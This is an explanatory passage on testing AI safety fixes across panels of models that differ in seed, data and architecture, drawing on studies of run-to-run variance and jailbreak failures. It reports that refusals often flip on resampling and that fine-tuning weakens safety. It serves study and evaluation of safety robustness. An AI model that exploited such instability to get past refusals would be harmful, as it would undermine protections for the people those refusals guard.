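# Testing AI safety interventions on panels of models that differ in seed, data and architecture

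## What is a panel of matched models, and why is one training run not enough?

A panel of matched models is a set of AI models that are alike except for a few factors the experimenter varies, such as the random seed, the mixture of training data or the architecture. Researchers use panels to test safety interventions, which are changes to training or to a finished model that are meant to make its behaviour safer. They try the intervention on every member of the panel and compare each treated model with its untreated counterpart. They use several models despite the expense because training a neural network involves chance. If a developer applies an intervention to a single model and sees an improvement, the intervention may have caused it, or it may be a run artefact, an effect that appears in one training run but not in others that follow the same specification. The practice grew out of work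 on reproducibility in language processing around 2019 to 2021, and safety researchers took it up later.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) presents the problem as a puzzle about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A researcher takes one trained copy of BERT and measures a gender bias score of 0.35. The score is a correlation, which is high when the model links pronouns to occupations in line with the real share of women in those jobs, and near zero when it does not. The researcher applies an intervention meant to weaken the link, and the score falls to 0.25. Hoping to lower it further, the researcher trains a new copy with the intervention in place from the start, and measures 0.30.

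These scores are some evidence that the intervention works, because 0.35 and 0.25 come from the same model before and after treatment, but they are almost no evidence that it works better late than early. The model that scored 0.30 started from different random numbers, and among the untreated copies that Sellam and colleagues trained, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the starting seed. With that much variation, a gap of 0.05 between two separately trained models could be luck. Early treatment may even work better, and the model that received it may have had an unlucky run.

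### Where chance enters

A developer specifies a recipe, which consists of the data, the architecture and the settings. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any point during the run. For a present-day assistant, the run has two main parts. Pretraining starts with a network whose weights are random and adjusts them in small steps to predict text, one batch of documents at a time. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning. Much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests happens during post-training.

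A random seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, so the same seed produces the same draws. In pretraining, those draws determine the initial weights, the order of the documents and, if the recipe uses it, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. What a seed controls depends on the training stage. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), the pretraining seed sets the initial weights and data order together, with dropout off. The post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, because the weights come from the base model. Many smaller projects fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The added weights need a random start, so the seed in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) sets that start as well as the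 data order. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the seed also changes dropout, but not which items the model trains on. "Three seeds" can therefore mean far less variation in one paper than in another.

Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a sum depends on its order. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. An error of that size is harmless in most computations, but training feeds the result of each step into the next, so the error can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to vastly different final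 models. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even minute perturbations during an early "chaotic" phase reliably drive otherwise identical runs apart, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of methods for analysing the inner workings of language models, rerunning one configuration with the same code on a different GPU moved several scores by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Chang and colleagues repeated a whole pretraining run from its original seed, the new models' weaknesses were hardly more like the original's than those of models trained from a fresh seed. A seed is therefore better treated as a label for one random draw, since reusing it may not reproduce the same model.

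Chance also enters after training, when the model answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random, choosing less likely tokens more often at a higher "temperature". The same checkpoint may therefore refuse a request once and comply the next time. Answers can still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, because rounding differences can survive even with fixed seeds and one request at a time (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). On shared servers, the main cause is the changing number of requests. The server groups requests from several users into batches, and the size of the batch changes how it splits up sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines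 Lab as saying that this also happens on ordinary processors. A tiny difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer, because the model then continues from a different text. For this reason, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) counts two outputs as divergent from the first differing token onward.

A tester can easily reduce the noise from sampling answers by drawing twenty answers per question instead of one, or by writing more questions. But even a million answers from one checkpoint describe only one training run, so the narrow error bar around them leaves out the variation between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that randomness in training and randomness in answering compounded in the harmfulness scores of fine-tuned models.

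### Three claims, and the panel each one needs

People who report a safety fix tend to conflate three claims. The narrowest claim is that one checkpoint became safer. A broader claim is that models trained with a particular recipe are safer with the fix than without it. The broadest claim is that the method makes models safer whatever their data, architecture or developer.

Testing the checkpoint claim requires only a matched pair, not a panel. The pair is two models with the same origin, one with the intervention and one without, and the test needs enough questions and sampled answers to rule out noise. The drop from 0.35 to 0.25 in the BERT puzzle comes from a comparison of this kind, and a large enough test would show whether the fix changed that one copy. If the fix involves training, the result holds only for the treated copy, because applying the same fix to the same base model with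 another post-training seed might give a somewhat different model.

To test the recipe claim, the experimenter needs to run the recipe with several seeds, with a treated and an untreated version for each seed. How early in training these runs must start depends on what the claim covers. If the claim is that certain safety data helps when post-training a particular base model, several post-training seeds on that model are enough, and many groups have the budget for them. Testing whether a recipe gives safer models takes several pretraining runs, which few groups can fund. Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between the *artifact* that an experiment tests and the *procedure* that produced it.

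*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* acknowledges that its argument had taken the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, therefore B is worse", which assumes that running recipe A again would return x. Nobody on the project had checked this. Changing only the seed shows how much scores vary from "doing nothing at all", and an effect has to stand out from that variation before it can be attributed to the recipe. Similarly, Chang and colleagues point out that jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether specially worded prompts can get past a model's refusals, examine one checkpoint and treat the result as a property of its data and safety training.

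To support the method claim, members of the panel should differ in data mixture, architecture and size, and preferably in who built them. At least some of these configurations still need more than one seed, because otherwise an apparent difference between two architectures may only be a difference between two runs. If the fix helps under one data mixture and fails under another, its effect depends on the data, and an average over the panel would hide that interaction. A claim about "models in general" is still an extrapolation, however varied the panel, because the panel can include only models that someone has already built.

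Evidence for a broad claim also does not establish a narrow one. A method may reduce harmful answers on average across thirty models but have no effect on a thirty-first, which could be the one the developer releases.

Relying on a single run is sometimes defensible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, argues that one seed is enough when evidence from inside the run shows that variation between seeds must be small. It uses this rule to defend its own single-seed measurement of a tool that speeds up text generation, because the result varied by only about 1.6 percentage points across temperature settings. However, it rules out single-seed claims about gains from training and about stability across runs, which include most claims people want to make about safety interventions. Even the exception is debatable, because similar results across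 one model's temperature settings are at best indirect evidence about a model from another training run.

### Equally good models that behave differently

Language researchers learned to distrust single training runs from results published in 2019 and 2020, on models that are tiny by current standards. The clearest early demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT on MNLI. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

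On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then gave them HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. Telling subject from object is enough to see that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where guessing would give 50%, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

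Every copy failed another category of the same test, passives ("The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor"), with accuracies between 0% and 4%. That failure seems to come from the recipe, at least with this pretrained BERT, whereas results on swapped subjects and objects varied from run to run. Someone who tested a single copy and saw it fail both categories could not have told which failure was specific to that run.

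McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can end at many points that fit the data equally well, and that the starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. Later work is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 copies by which valley of the loss landscape (the surface that training descends) they lay in, and got essentially the same groups as when sorting them by HANS score.

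D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the phenomenon its general name. Write $R_P(f)$ for the average error of a model $f$ on data drawn from the training distribution $P$. A training procedure is underspecified when there is a large set of models

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R_P(f) \text{ is close to the lowest achievable}\}$$

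any of which it might return. Ordinary testing measures $R_P$, so it cannot choose among the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, however differently they behave on other data.

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. Early infections in this model grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ and one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ both grow at 0.2 a day and fit the same early curve, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two equally good fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and which one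 the fitting software produces depends on the starting guess it is given.

They found the same pattern in working systems by retraining them with new seeds, checking that ordinary performance stayed about the same, and then running stress tests. Fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. In one task, models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar degree. A panel that varied only the fine-tuning seed would have missed the differences between pretraining runs.

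D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns the wrong thing because it improves performance on the training data. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining the same way will not help, because every run should pick up the same flaw, so developers need different data or a different objective. Under underspecification, the runs behave differently and some may be fine, so developers need a further constraint that picks out the good ones. A safety intervention can be such a constraint. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating single stress-test results as "statements about individual model checkpoints" and comparing architectures or learning algorithms only over several seeds.

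How far these results carry over to present-day assistants has to be tested, because the language models in these studies were small classifiers with no training to refuse requests. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended an existing family of text-generating models to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes. It found language modelling "largely stable" with some exceptions, which is less variation than the BERT results might suggest. But those were base models, so the finding leaves open whether refusals vary as little between runs as BERT's ordinary test scores or as much as its handling of doctors and lawyers.

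## How much does safety behaviour vary between runs of the same recipe?

Safety behaviour varies enough between runs to matter, and what varies depends on the source of randomness. Sampling changes a model's decisions mainly on borderline requests. Repeating fine-tuning with a new seed can shift the overall rate of harmful answers by several percentage points. Repeating pretraining on the same data also changes which requests the model fails on.

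### Repeated answers from one checkpoint

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept the models fixed and varied only the sampling. Four open-weight assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, answered 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then classified each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

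Each model answered each request twenty times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests drew answers with different labels. This overstates how often two answers under one setting would differ, because twenty answers have more chances to disagree than two and the temperature also varied. When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of requests drew answers with different labels at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

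Many of these flips are mild, between partial help and either full refusal or full compliance. The average share of requests that flip at least once in the 20 answers drops from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. The judge also adds noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the requests, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. The true number may be higher, because this check works only where the answers match exactly.

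Instability is also concentrated in certain subjects. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen argues that safety training probably gives clear guidance on self-harm, while it is less clear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The same model would look more stable on a benchmark with fewer copyright questions.

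In a model's overall score, flips in the two directions partly cancel. Suppose the model complies with request $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the tester collects one answer to each of $n$ requests. If the answers are independent, the score varies between repetitions of the test with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Requests that the model always refuses or always fulfils add nothing to this sum, and for a given average compliance rate the sum is largest when all the $p_i$ are equal. With 440 requests and an average compliance rate of 0.775, the standard deviation is therefore at most 2 percentage points. Even with such a stable average, a user who is refused may still succeed by asking again. For the 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once, Larsen estimated that the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two.

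### A new seed in fine-tuning or post-training

The figure of 440 requests comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, in which Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada retrained the models instead of only resampling their answers. They fine-tuned two small assistants, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on general question-and-answer data with all safety-related questions removed, then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. They ran every combination of model and dataset with five seeds. The 150 fine-tuned checkpoints come from only 30 training runs, because each run contributed five checkpoints, one after each pass through the data.

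Fine-tuning on harmless data substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled, for both models and both datasets. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the share was 0.73 under one seed and 0.82 under another.

That nine-point gap is the widest of many, and it seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where random sampling adds to the variation from training. With a sampling standard deviation of up to 2 points, five scores from one unchanged model would typically span up to 4.6 points, so the seed probably explains only part of the gap. Fraser and colleagues attribute any spread at temperature 0 entirely to the training seed. This is nearly right, but Larsen's results show that answers can differ slightly even at temperature 0.

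The spread between seeds was large enough to affect conclusions. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that someone testing a single fine-tuned model could have found the opposite. The choice of training answers had a clearer effect. Llama was far less harmful after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers than after they fine-tuned it on human-written answers to the same questions. They concluded that most of the damage to safety comes from the new content rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

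Two further sets of results show a seed effect of similar size. *SafeEvo* (2026) tests a safety method that updates only the parameters it identifies as responsible for refusals, and compares it with updating the same number of parameters chosen at random. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of successful attacks varied across training seeds by 2.4 to 7.0 points either side of the mean. For Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded on average 5.5% of the time with the method and 20.3% with random updates, a gap well beyond that spread. For a Mistral model, the gap was 7.2 points, while the rate with random updates alone varied by 7.0 points either side of its mean. The confidence intervals for these gaps come from resampling the prompts, so they reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts but leave out much of the uncertainty from differences between runs.

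Chang and colleagues found the same variation while checking that they could reproduce the published post-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Changing only the seed that sets the order of examples during preference optimisation changed the refusal rate by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The largest shift was in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, three models that differed only in this seed refused 29.7%, 30.9% and 37.3%. A developer who compared one run before a change with one run after it, and saw over-refusal fall by seven points, could not rule out the seed as the cause.

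At this stage of training, reusing the seed does nearly reproduce the model. When Chang and colleagues repeated the preference optimisation with the same seed, no refusal rate changed by more than 1.6 points. This may be because the sensitivity that Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues measured occurs early in training, and post-training starts from a network long past that chaotic phase.

### A new pretraining run

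For their main experiment, Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. It contains one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 data mixtures (which they call data recipes), with three pretraining seeds for each mixture. They gave all 75 base models the same safety post-training using two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models.

Every model then gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get past refusals, and a classifier called WildGuard marked which answers were refusals. This gave each model a failure rate for each prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated these rates for every pair of models, correcting for the noise that remains with only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 means that two models are weak and strong on the same prompts. For the prompts on which one model failed at least nine times in ten, they also counted how many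 the other model failed at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Near-certain failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data mixture | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data mixture only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance in one model's failure rates that another model's failure rates account for. This share is about 97% for two models from the same pretraining run, 66% for models from two runs on the same data, and 61% if the data differ as well. Changing the run accounts for most of the drop. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 data mixtures.

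Even the lowest correlation is high, because all the models tend to refuse the bluntest requests and comply under the strongest attacks. On a subset of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how hard each request was to refuse and how strong each attack was, and subtract both effects. The difference in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. What remains is specific enough to identify the run. Given a model's failure rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts, they picked out the other model from the same pretraining run, among all 75 runs, 98% of the time.

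A second run can still fail on the prompts that defeat the first. On the 10% of prompts where a model failed most often, another run on the same data failed 93% as often. The most successful attack method was less consistent between runs. Of 91 methods, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed.

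Chang and colleagues next tested whether sharing a seed explains why models from one pretraining run are so alike. They repeated one run twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. In a short test of such repeats, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. By the end of training, the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as two runs with different seeds are from each other.

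After post-training, the failure rates of models from runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844. For this data mixture, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run, so sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference. All these runs predicted text about equally well despite their different failure rates, which is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

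Even the small advantage of a shared seed may not generalize. On harmless prompts, same-seed models agreed slightly less than models from different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). All the repeats are of one original run, and the confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of run.

Whether the pretraining run accounts for most of the variation may also depend on what the test measures. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhong and colleagues on families of BERT models, in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on ordinary task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. Measures of bias, however, did shift with the pretraining seed. Perhaps fine-tuning determines the behaviour it directly trains, while other behaviour still depends on what the base model happened to learn.

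### Which requests fail, and how often

A correlation between two models' failure rates does not measure how high those rates are. If one model fails ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their failure rates correlate perfectly even though the first model is clearly less safe. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average failure rate separately and found that the data mattered much more in that analysis.

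The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rate across the 150 models, the base model within a mixture for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A developer who wants fewer failures overall therefore has good reason to work on the data, but has to test a particular model to learn which requests it fails on.

These percentages are rough, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data mixture, 16% to 59% for the base model, and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. They also depend on which mixtures are in the panel, since 25 nearly identical datasets would explain little of the variation. Still, on the central estimate, half of the variation comes from chance in training. With one model per data mixture, comparisons of two mixtures ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

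It is uncertain how much of this applies to present-day assistants. One billion parameters is small, and all the models share one architecture and one post-training method. The difference in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, but three sizes are too few to predict the difference in models a hundred times larger. The difference barely changed (0.178 against 0.175) when Chang and colleagues swapped the safety data used in supervised fine-tuning for other public data, though they tried this on only one data mixture. The models were also weak at refusing. Twelve that Chang and colleagues checked refused only 70% to 78% of plainly harmful requests, even with no attack, so there was more room for runs to differ than in an assistant that refuses nearly all such requests.

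The judge is a more immediate problem, because WildGuard misses many refusals. By its labels, the models failed on 52.8% of answers on average, but an audit by hand suggests about 27.8%. If WildGuard repeats a mistake on the near-identical answers of two models from one run, it will make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. Without the noise correction, the difference between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by WildGuard's. The interval for the hand-labelled difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which supports the direction of the result but leaves its size less certain.

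### Is run-to-run variation mostly harmless?

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) argues that variance between training runs of image classifiers is "harmless and inevitable". Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. But when he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

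The formula for sampling noise explains this if $p_i$ now stands for the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If each run's errors on different images are independent, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the excess, $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.03$ points, can reflect real differences in quality, so the runs are practically equal on new images of the same kind.

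Jordan called the variance inevitable because the networks are well calibrated as a group. Among images that 30% to 40% of the networks label as cats, 30% to 40% are cats. The networks must therefore disagree about such images, and on a finite test these disagreements make their scores differ. The source of randomness hardly matters. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 made runs disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for a completely new seed. Chang and colleagues later found something similar with their same-seed runs.

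Some of the safety results fit this account. If individual errors are largely luck, different runs should fail on different prompts. Jordan's networks likewise disagreed on about 5% of images while being equally accurate. He could call this harmless because he measured quality as an average over randomly drawn images, where every error counts the same. But people who try to get past a model's refusals choose their prompts and can try again, so it matters to them which prompts the model fails on.

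If failures on different prompts were independent, the failure rate over 3,212 prompts would have a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points between models trained on the same data, whatever the probability of failure on each prompt. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so some models must fail more often across many prompts at once. Part of the excess may arise because some prompts are similar, so that a model with one weakness fails on a whole group of them, but that is still a real difference between models.

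The calibration argument also applies poorly to safety behaviour. A blurred photograph may leave it unclear whether the animal is a cat, but a plainly dangerous request has one right answer, so ambiguity can't explain why a run gets it wrong. Requests about copyright, where Larsen found most of the instability, may be more ambiguous.

The final version of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) names two exceptions to Jordan's conclusion, cases where runs really do differ in quality. The first is unstable training. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model, Jordan estimated the real standard deviation between runs at 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger. The second is a test that differs from the training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a real standard deviation of 0.034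 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. Safety tests resemble the sketches, since people write jailbreak prompts to get around what a model learned in training. Jordan did not know why variation between runs grows when the test data differs from the training data.

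## How is a panel built, and what does each kind of variation isolate?

Chang and colleagues could identify the pretraining run as the source of most of the differences in which prompts fail, because some pairs of their models differed only in that run. Models downloaded from different developers rarely allow such a comparison. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) point out in *DataDecide* that off-the-shelf models differ in data, optimiser and modelling decisions all at once. To build a panel, an experimenter has to choose which factors to vary and which combinations to train, and keep everything else equal.

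### Seeds, initial weights and data order

Changing the pretraining seed while keeping the recipe fixed shows how much behaviour varies by chance, but not which source of randomness caused the variation, because one seed usually controls several. In *PolyPythias*, the training software shuffled documents before cutting the text into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changed which documents shared a sequence, as well as the document order and the initial weights.

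To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, an experimenter needs runs that share one and differ in the other. Chang and colleagues made partial reruns that each took their initial weights from one original run and their data order from another. Sharing only one of these factors did not make models detectably more alike. Consistent with this, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that small models that predict text one byte at a time disagreed only about 4% more when they differed in both factors than when they differed only in initial weights. Changing either factor seems to be enough to get a different model, so a safety panel can usually change both together.

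Deliberately ordering the training data is a different kind of variation from shuffling it at random. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on a block of web text and a block of safety text, in opposite orders. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Both copies then received the same post-training, which ended with preference optimisation for helpfulness. As a side effect, this last stage reduced refusals. On the harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark, the refusal rate fell by 34.8 percentage points for the copy that read the safety text last and by 50.7 for the copy that read it first. Moving the safety data to the end therefore changes the training recipe, and an experimenter should treat its position as a separate factor.

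Changing only the post-training seed takes little compute, but the resulting models all share one pretraining run. A fix that depends on some peculiarity of that run may work on ten models made this way and fail on all others.

### Data mixture, architecture and size

Each new data mixture requires a new pretraining run, so random variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides an example from outside safety. It tests a method that trains a model on artificial sequences, such as strings of interleaved brackets, before ordinary text. Across several mixtures and model sizes, the method's effect on a grammar test was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. These sign changes could be due to chance rather than an interaction with data or size, because the effect ranged from −0.3 to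 +0.9 points over three seeds on a single mixture at 3 billion parameters. The method's average gain on other tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points under all three seeds, so the seed had little effect there.

The mixture can also vary by chance if the developer draws documents at random from a larger pool. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied the seed that selects the documents while holding the training seed fixed. For random selections from one collection of educational web pages, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 points across selections and 0.41 across training seeds. At a larger scale, it was 0.45 across selections and 0.09 across training seeds. These figures are rough because each is based on only three seeds, but they suggest that a panel that uses the same selection for every model leaves out a source of variation that matters about as much as the training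 seed.

Even with enough runs, a difference between mixtures can be hard to interpret. DataDecide includes versions of the Dolma corpus with code or Reddit posts removed. Because the number of training tokens is fixed, removing code also increases the amount of everything else. A better mixture may also make the model more capable, which could change how it handles harmful requests even if the mixture contains nothing relevant to safety.

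Architecture is easier to isolate, because researchers can train different networks on exactly the same text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models, using the same six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer (the standard design for language models), a state-space model called Mamba and a recurrent network called RWKV. For a given seed, all three were trained on the same sequences at the same steps, with words split into tokens in the same way. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, across architectures as well as seeds. These were base models trained for only 4,000 steps, so the result doesn't show that a safety fix would carry over from one architecture to another.

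Such a comparison still has two confounds. The three networks differed slightly in size, between 130 and 169 million parameters, and a learning rate that suits one architecture may work badly for another. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, helps with the second problem, at least within the transformer family. It provides a collection of models with many shapes and up to 2 billion parameters, trained with different learning rates and cooldowns. The cooldown is the stage at the end of training when the learning rate falls.

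Nobody can change a model's size and leave everything else alone. The computation needed for training is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If a large and a small model read the same number of tokens, the large one uses more computation, and if they use the same computation, the large one reads fewer tokens. The model in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and used about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations to read 7 billion tokens. With the same budget, a one-billion-parameter model could read about 50 billion.

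In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models used both more data and more computation. They also set the batch size and learning rate separately for each size, since settings that suit one size would handicap another. Differences between sizes therefore reflect the whole training configuration. That may be the comparison a developer wants, because developers rarely enlarge a model without also changing how they train it.

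### A layout of 36 models

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a safety fix's effect depends on chance or on the data. One reasonable panel has three data mixtures (A, B and C), with three pretraining seeds for each. The experimenter then post-trains each resulting base model with two seeds, running each seed with and without the fix.

| Data mixture | Base model | Post-training seed 1 | Post-training seed 2 |
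|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | without, with | without, with |
| A | A2 | without, with | without, with |
| A | A3 | without, with | without, with |
| B | B1 | without, with | without, with |
| B | B2 | without, with | without, with |
| B | B3 | without, with | without, with |
| C | C1 | without, with | without, with |
| C | C2 | without, with | without, with |
| C | C3 | without, with | without, with |

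The panel has nine base models, 18 matched pairs and 36 models. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. The fix is crossed with the other factors because each combination of mixture and seeds appears both with and without it. The pretraining runs, by contrast, are nested in the mixtures. Run A1 belongs to mixture A and has no counterpart under mixture B. Giving A1 and B1 the same seed number would not make them counterparts, since they are trained on different documents. Chang and colleagues found that even on identical data, a shared seed made two runs only slightly more alike.

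Each pair gives one estimate of the fix's effect. Comparing the two pairs in a row shows how much that estimate varies with the post-training seed. Rows within a mixture also differ in their pretraining run. To compare mixtures, the experimenter averages the six pairs in each. Suppose the fix reduces harmful answers by an average of 10 points under A and B but only 2 under C. If the three base models under C show reductions of 1, 2 and 3 points, something about that mixture probably weakens the fix. If they show −8, 2 and 12, chance could easily explain the low average. With only one base model per mixture, the experimenter could not tell these cases apart.

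How much training the panel needs depends on when the fix is applied. If the fix is applied in post-training, the experimenter pretrains nine base models and post-trains each four times. If the fix filters the pretraining data, the number of pretraining runs doubles to 18. If the fix edits a finished model, nine pretraining runs and 18 post-training runs are enough, because the other 18 models are edited copies.

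The two members of a pair should also share their post-training seed. If the fix adds training examples, though, the same seed produces a different order because it shuffles a longer list. Giving the model without the fix a neutral example in place of each safety example avoids this, since all the other examples then stay in the same position.

### Forking from one checkpoint

Every pair in the table comes from forking, which means copying a checkpoint and continuing to train the copies separately. Those forks were made at the end of pretraining, but a fork can be made earlier. Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, about 1% of the earlier total, and all six then had identical post-training. This saves five long pretraining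 runs. It also makes the comparison more precise, because all the branches share any peculiarities of the original run, which therefore largely cancel out when the branches are compared.

The drawback is that every branch inherits the same pretraining run. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training and evaluation with three seeds, so their error bars include random variation from those stages but not from the pretraining run that all six branches share. If the effect depends on something particular to that run, testing more branches from it will not reveal this.

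Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much variety forking costs. They forked their byte-level models at four points in training, let each copy read the remaining data in a different order, and compared the copies with fully independent runs. Their measure of disagreement is how much the prediction error falls when the models' predictions are averaged, which is zero if the models agree. If $b$ is the amount of training before the fork and $T$ the total, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

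$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

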